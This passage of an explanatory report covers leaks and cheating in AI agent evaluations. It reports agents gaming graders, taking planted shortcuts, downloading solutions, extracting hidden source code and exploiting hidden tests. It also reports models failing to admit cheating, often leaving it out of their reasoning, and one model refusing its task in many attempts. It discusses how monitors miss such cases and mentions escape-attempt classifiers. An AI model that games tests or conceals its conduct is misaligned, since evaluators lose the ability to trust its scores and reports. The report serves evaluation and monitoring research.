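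AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI describes these changes as the first phase, with more to come.

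These changes are meant to improve safety, but they should also reduce leaks. AISI said in August that evaluators would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and that it wanted network controls that kept as much realism as possible. It was also adding checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had made that route seem impossible to agents, which gives them more reason to look for a shortcut.

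Anthropic has chosen stricter isolation for outside organisations that test its models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that testers must use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and confirm whether tasks are possible. They must also have the model look for flaws in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* quotes the company as saying it has built a classifier to detect escape attempts in its own environments. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators who use such a system need to decide in advance how to score a task that it ends early.

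The strongest reason to seal an environment is that prevention doesn't depend on detecting leaks afterwards. An audit works well when leaks are rare. Suppose 3% of 1,000 passes depend on a leak and the audit catches 80% of these. Of the 976 passes left, 6 (about 0.6%) are bad. If 73% of passes depend on a leak, as Fable 5's violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro might suggest, the same audit discards more than half the passes, and 146 of the 416 left (35%) are still bad, too many for the evaluator to trust the results.

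Asking the agents whether they cheated doesn't solve this problem. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably report it when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

There are also good reasons to leave access open. Some abilities can be tested only in an open environment, such as finding a reliable source among thousands of poor ones on the live web. An open test can also reveal routes that nobody thought to close, and it shows whether an agent will take a shortcut when one is available. Someone who plans to give the agent a browser would want to know this, and a perfectly sealed test can't show it.

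Sealing is usually the better choice for public coding tasks such as those in SWE-bench, because the fixes are online and the score is meant to measure whether an agent can repair new bugs. It also makes sense when small differences between models matter, since one undetected leak can change their order. Open access with an audit is better suited to research on the live web, if few of the questions have published answers. It is also attractive when underestimating an agent would be the worse mistake, as in tests of how much damage a model could help an attacker do. But those are often the tests where an agent with internet access could do the most harm, so AISI's limited and monitored access seems more sensible there than either extreme.

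Evaluators can reduce the drawbacks of sealing by putting more of the admissible information inside the sealed environment. In the robot task, they could install the missing package before the test begins. For the calendar bug, they could provide the library's manual and a copy of the package registry that stops at the date of the bug. This takes work for every task, and evaluators will sometimes forget something an honest agent needs, but they should be able to find out what was missing by reading failed trajectories.

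New or private tasks make open internet access safer, but this protection may not last beyond the first test. An agent that can read the web can often also write to it, as AISI's exercise showed, so it could make a private task public during the test.

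## Measuring how much leaked information changed the score

An evaluator who leaves some access open, or who discovers a leak after the test, has to work out how much the information the agent gained changed the score. Counting the leaks doesn't measure this, because an agent may see a published fix and ignore it, or copy one it could have found on its own.

### Exposure, use, dependence and inflation

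*Exposure* is the share of attempts in which inadmissible information entered the agent's context. *Use* is the share in which the agent acted on that information. A pass is *dependent* if nothing in the trajectory other than the leak would support the submitted work. *Score inflation* is the difference between the measured score and the score the agent would have had without leaks. Unlike the other three, it compares the attempts that took place with hypothetical ones.

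Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks once each and would solve 60% of them without using leaked information. It sees a leak on 100 of the tasks and passes 95 of those. In 10 of these passes, it had already written a correct solution before it saw the leak. It used the leak in the other 90 attempts and passed 85 of them.

The inflation depends on how the agent would have done on those 100 tasks without help. Let $e$ be the share of tasks with a leak, $q$ the agent's success rate on them and $h$ its honest success rate on the same tasks. The inflation is

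$$\Delta = e(q-h)$$

If the leaked tasks are of average difficulty, the leak raises the score by $0.10 \times (95-60) = 3.5$ percentage points. If they are hard, and the agent would have solved only 20% of them without the leak, it raises the score by $0.10 \times (95-20) = 7.5$ points.

| | Leaked tasks are average | Leaked tasks are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10% | 10% |
| Use | 9% | 9% |
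| Dependent passes, as a share of all attempts | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Honest score on all tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Measured score | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| Score inflation | 3.5 points | 7.5 points |

The inflation more than doubles, although the counts of exposure, use and dependent passes stay the same. The hard case may be more realistic for coding, because the agents in Gui's tests searched for repairs mostly when they were stuck. An agent that copies fixes it could have written itself produces the opposite pattern. For example, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs but lost only 14 points under Cursor's strict harness. Inflation can also be negative if a leak misleads the agent.

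### What reviewers can find in a transcript

A transcript audit is best at finding whether an agent saw leaked information, because the leaked text normally appears in the transcript as the result of an action. Deciding whether the agent used the information takes more judgement, and deciding whether a pass depended on it takes more still. An audit alone can't measure how much the leak raised the score, because a transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done without the leak.

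CAISI started with overzealous AI reviewers, which flagged every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged cases and tightened the criteria. This order makes sense because people checking flagged cases can remove false alarms but can't find cases the reviewers missed. When reviewer models disagreed about a transcript, CAISI took this as a sign that a rule was unclear and rewrote it. Clearer rules in the prompts given to the tested agents also reduced false alarms.

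Some leaks are hard to recognise from a single message. An agent may open a page at step 12 and submit an answer from it at step 60, with ordinary work in between. An earlier AISI study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tasks used a language model to label messages one at a time, a method AISI called rudimentary. The study also found faults that lower scores. One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was a poor measure of its ability. An evaluator who corrects only for leaks will lower every score, including those that were already too low.

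AISI, CAISI and other evaluators have since written a joint paper on building transcript scanners and checking their accuracy. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the paper and Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for doing this.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) assesses dependence by tracing where each value in an answer came from. A program uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to pick out the values that matter, then looks for them in the trajectory. A value is "derived" if it appears in the output of a command the agent ran, "given" if it came from the prompt or an input, "typed" if the agent wrote it by hand, and "ungrounded" if it appears nowhere. A language model judges the unclear cases and flags one only by a majority of three votes.

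The method deliberately lets some bad passes through to avoid flagging honest runs. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent makes up a number and has a program print it, the number looks derived. An answer that a command downloaded from the web might also look derived under the same definition. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam cleared all four of the framework's checks. The other 65 didn't necessarily involve leaks, because a pass can also fail if the agent's score varies between runs, the agent made a false claim about its work, or the original scorer doesn't reproduce the result.

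### AISI's five models

AISI's July 2026 study of cheating shows how much a reviewer's findings depend on which part of the transcript they read. A language model monitored the full trajectories of five models on cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model attempted to cheat.

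| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate could be off by two or three points in either direction through chance alone, so the order of the three GPT models means little. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, but five models from two companies are too few to settle that.

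These figures include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised scores. AISI says it reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and knows of no successful cheating that went uncaught in them. It presents the monitor's rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases, but this is strictly true only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used cases that people had found to estimate how many the monitor missed.

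Asking the models was much less useful. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was permitted, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Their answers therefore depend on their honesty and on how they interpret the rules.

The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable basis for comparing how often they cheated. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating, because the model determines when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning could therefore have caught at most 13% of Opus 4.7's detected cases and 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The full monitor found cheating rates of 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the reasoning-only monitor would have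 found at most about 1.2% and 7.6%. At those upper limits, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would have looked about six times as high as Opus 4.7's.

An explicit admission in the reasoning is still good evidence. It's the absence of one that proves little.

### Rerunning with a surface removed

Evaluators can estimate inflation more directly by removing the source of the leak, such as a search tool or the version history, and rerunning the same tasks. As with Cursor's strict harness, the drop in score may be too large because the agent also loses information it was allowed to use, or too small because it finds the answer another way.

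Chance is a bigger problem than it may seem. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tasks once under each condition, and the scores are near 60%. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

so the evaluator could easily miss an inflation of 3.5 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions helps somewhat, and five attempts per task under each condition would bring the error down to 1.4 points or less. Repeated attempts matter because agents are erratic. In Sediqin and colleagues' study, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, did not stay in the same band of pass, partial or fail over five runs.

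To save money, an evaluator might rerun only the passes that involved a leak. This creates a different error, because those attempts were chosen partly because they succeeded. If an agent solves each task in a group 70% of the time, about 30% of its passes will become failures on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Some of the 114 tasks that a model no longer solved in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* after the researchers blocked GitHub may have failed by chance in this way. The evaluator can correct for this by also rerunning the same tasks with the leak left open and comparing the two sets of reruns.

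### Planted shortcuts

Evaluators can also build tasks with a shortcut they already know about. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with machine learning tasks. An agent receives a table of training data and a public test set, and writes a program that predicts a target value for each row. The researchers then score the program again on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work.

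In one of the tasks, many rows come from the same source, such as one device. The target for a row from source $e$ is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ holds the row's 50 measurements and $b_e$ is an offset that belongs to the source. An honest model can learn $\beta$, which applies to any device, but can't predict $b_e$ from the measurements. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each device's average instead. The hidden test contains only new devices, so there the lookup is useless.

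Another task has near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In the last task, every label is a coin flip, so an agent can honestly achieve only 50% accuracy. Consistently higher accuracy comes from fitting the public labels.

Seven agents made 180 runs each. Two AI judges flagged runs whose final program relied on a shortcut, which on average was 57.1% of them. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared devices, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with random labels. On the random-label task, the median accuracy was 25 points higher on the public test than on the hidden one for flagged runs, and half a point higher for the others.

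The gap between public and hidden scores is the most valuable part of the design, because it measures inflation without anyone having to guess what the agent was thinking. But it doesn't independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding. A third judge, from a model family that none of the agents belonged to, gave a similar rate of 59.5%.

Some of this behaviour may not count as reward hacking. In half of the runs, the prompt asked the agent only to optimise the public score, and an agent that looks up device averages is doing that with data it was given. The runs with an explicit rule against such shortcuts are better evidence of misbehaviour. The shortcut rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often with the rule than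 without it.

Unlike the models in AISI's study, most of these agents revealed that they knew about the shortcut. Six of the seven did so in at least 88% of their runs that both judges counted as hacked. The agents had more occasion to mention the shortcut because they had to log their experiments and write a summary. They also had less reason to leave it out, since in half the runs nobody had told them it was wrong.

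### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* takes tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the agent is told to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to reject 7. The agent is also told to follow the instructions when they conflict with the tests, so every pass means that it disobeyed the instructions.

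In an experiment with models from 2025, agents could read and edit the tests for SWE-bench tasks that had been altered so that they could be passed only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected result was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

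The rates probably overstate how often agents would cheat on ordinary tasks, because an agent that can't finish honestly has more reason to cheat. The benchmark is more useful for testing monitors. Since practically every pass is a known case of cheating, researchers can count how many cases a monitor misses. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The benchmark has almost no honest passes, so evaluators need a separate set of them to measure how often a monitor flags honest agents.

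ImpossibleBench tests grader gaming, but an evaluator could build a similar test for leaks by removing the evidence an honest agent needs and leaving the answer in an old note or stray file. A correct answer would then have to come from the leak, the model's training or a lucky guess. The evaluator could rule out training by inventing the facts. As with BaitBench, the result would show how readily an agent uses a planted shortcut, not how many shortcuts an existing benchmark contains.

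### Leaks that the logs don't show

An audit can miss information that an agent gained inside a subagent or memory system, or that a developer built into the agent, if the harness doesn't record it. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed an agent called OB-1 from its leaderboard because its program contained encrypted solutions. A reviewer who read only the agent's actions might have seen it answer without searching, which can look like skill.

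Rerunning the test without memory or subagents would show their total effect on the score, even if no log exists, but not how much of that effect came from leaks. In the calendar example, the agent scored 60% with notes and 40% without them, and the whole gap came from legitimate experience. It's better to remove only the suspect part, for example by deleting notes from earlier attempts at the same tasks or by applying the main agent's network limits to its subagents.

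Evaluators can also trace a leak without logs by altering a stray copy of the answer, as in the capture-the-flag example, because the altered version identifies its source no matter how many subagents passed it along. If the altered version doesn't appear in the agent's output, the agent may still have read it and rejected it.

| Method | What it measures best | What it can't establish alone | Unlogged memory and subagents |
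|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript audit | Exposure, and often use | What the agent would have scored honestly | Misses them |
| Rerun with a surface removed | Total effect of the surface on the score | Whether lost points came from leaks or admissible information | Includes their effect |
| Planted shortcut | Use of a known shortcut | How common such shortcuts are in other tests | Can reveal them if the planted information is distinctive |
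| Impossible task | Willingness to pass by a shortcut, and a monitor's misses | How often agents cheat when they can succeed honestly | Reveals a pass but not its source |

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs, of which 700 passed, and an AI judge flags 90 of the passes as leaked. Checks by hand put its precision at 0.95 (the share of flagged passes that really are leaked) and its recall at 0.80 (the share of leaked passes that it flags). The estimated total is

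$$L = \frac{90 \times 0.95}{0.80} \approx 107$$

About 21 leaked passes therefore remain among those that the judge cleared, and four or five of the flagged passes involved no leak. The evaluator knows roughly how many mistakes the judge made but not which runs they affect, so the evaluator can correct an average but can't tell whether a particular pass was leaked.

The estimate is much more sensitive to recall than to precision. If the judge in the example had a recall of only 0.42, like the weakest result on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, the same 90 flags would imply about 204 leaked passes, almost twice as many. Recall is also harder to measure, because finding the leaks the judge missed means reading passes it cleared, most of which contain nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues' recall figure was based on at most twelve leaks.

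Testing a judge on leaks people have already found can make it look better than it is, because those leaks tend to be easy to detect. A similar doubt applies to Luo and colleagues' judges. A random sample of the passes the judge cleared gives a fairer estimate, but it may need to be large, since only 21 of the 610 cleared passes in the example are leaked.

The evaluator must then decide how to score the 107 leaked passes. Counting them as failures gives a score of $593/1000 = 59.3\%$, discarding those runs gives $593/893 \approx 66.4\%$, and counting them as successes leaves the score at 70%.

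Each choice amounts to a guess about how often the agent would have passed those tasks honestly. Writing $h$ for that rate, the score without leaks is

$$\frac{593 + 107h}{1000}$$

Counting leaked passes as failures assumes that $h$ is 0, and accepting them assumes that it is 1. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have passed 66.4% of the leaked tasks, the same rate as on the rest. If the leaked tasks were hard and $h$ was 0.2, the score would be about 61.4%, much closer to the result of counting them as failures. A rerun with the channel closed can be used to estimate $h$, so audits work best when combined with reruns.

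Counting leaked passes as failures is a reasonable way to discourage cheating or to score whether an agent did the work as instructed, but it isn't a neutral estimate of ability.

### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

This choice matters far more in some evaluations than in the example. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

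| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. This helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

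METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is reasonable, but those scores would need the same scrutiny for cheating before they could confirm the conclusion. Publishing all three estimates was more informative than choosing one, because it shows readers that the model's score depends mainly on how the evaluator treats cheating.

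### What evaluators should publish

Developers who submit results to the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard must include the trajectory of every passing trial. An AI judge reviews all the trajectories, and a trial scores 0 if the agent exploited a loophole, such as by finding the solution online. Developers can dispute the judge's findings, and the Terminal-Bench team says it will publish the judge so that developers can check their results before submitting.

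The team uses "cheating" only for developers who alter the benchmark or give their agent information about its tasks, and it removes their submissions. The agent's conduct can be hard to separate from the developer's. The agent ForgeCode starts by writing itself a file of instructions. In several trials, it downloaded the solution and put it in that file, where it would read it as guidance in later steps. The team rescored those trials to 0 but did not list the submission as removed.

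CAISI recommends a more flexible approach that depends on how common violations are. If they are rare, evaluators may be able to find them by reviewing transcripts afterwards and discard the affected runs. If they are common, evaluators might build a judge into the scorer that marks them as failures. The choice between discarding and failing runs affects the score more when violations are common. Suppose an agent passes 700 of 1,000 runs. If 7 of those passes relied on leaked information, discarding them gives a score of 69.8% and failing them gives 69.3%. If 107 did, the two scores are about seven points apart.

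CAISI also advises evaluators to share transcripts, because other people can find problems that the evaluator missed, as happened with SWE-bench's version history. Evaluators who want to keep part of a test secret can share a representative subset. If they can't share any transcripts, they can describe how they set up the test and reviewed the results. The description of the review should probably include the number of flagged passes, the judge's estimated precision and recall, and the score under each treatment, so that readers can correct the score themselves.

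Sharing the transcript of a successful attempt is risky because the transcript usually contains a working solution that a later agent might find online. CAISI suggests giving out solution files only on request or protecting them against automated copying, and the same precautions would suit transcripts.
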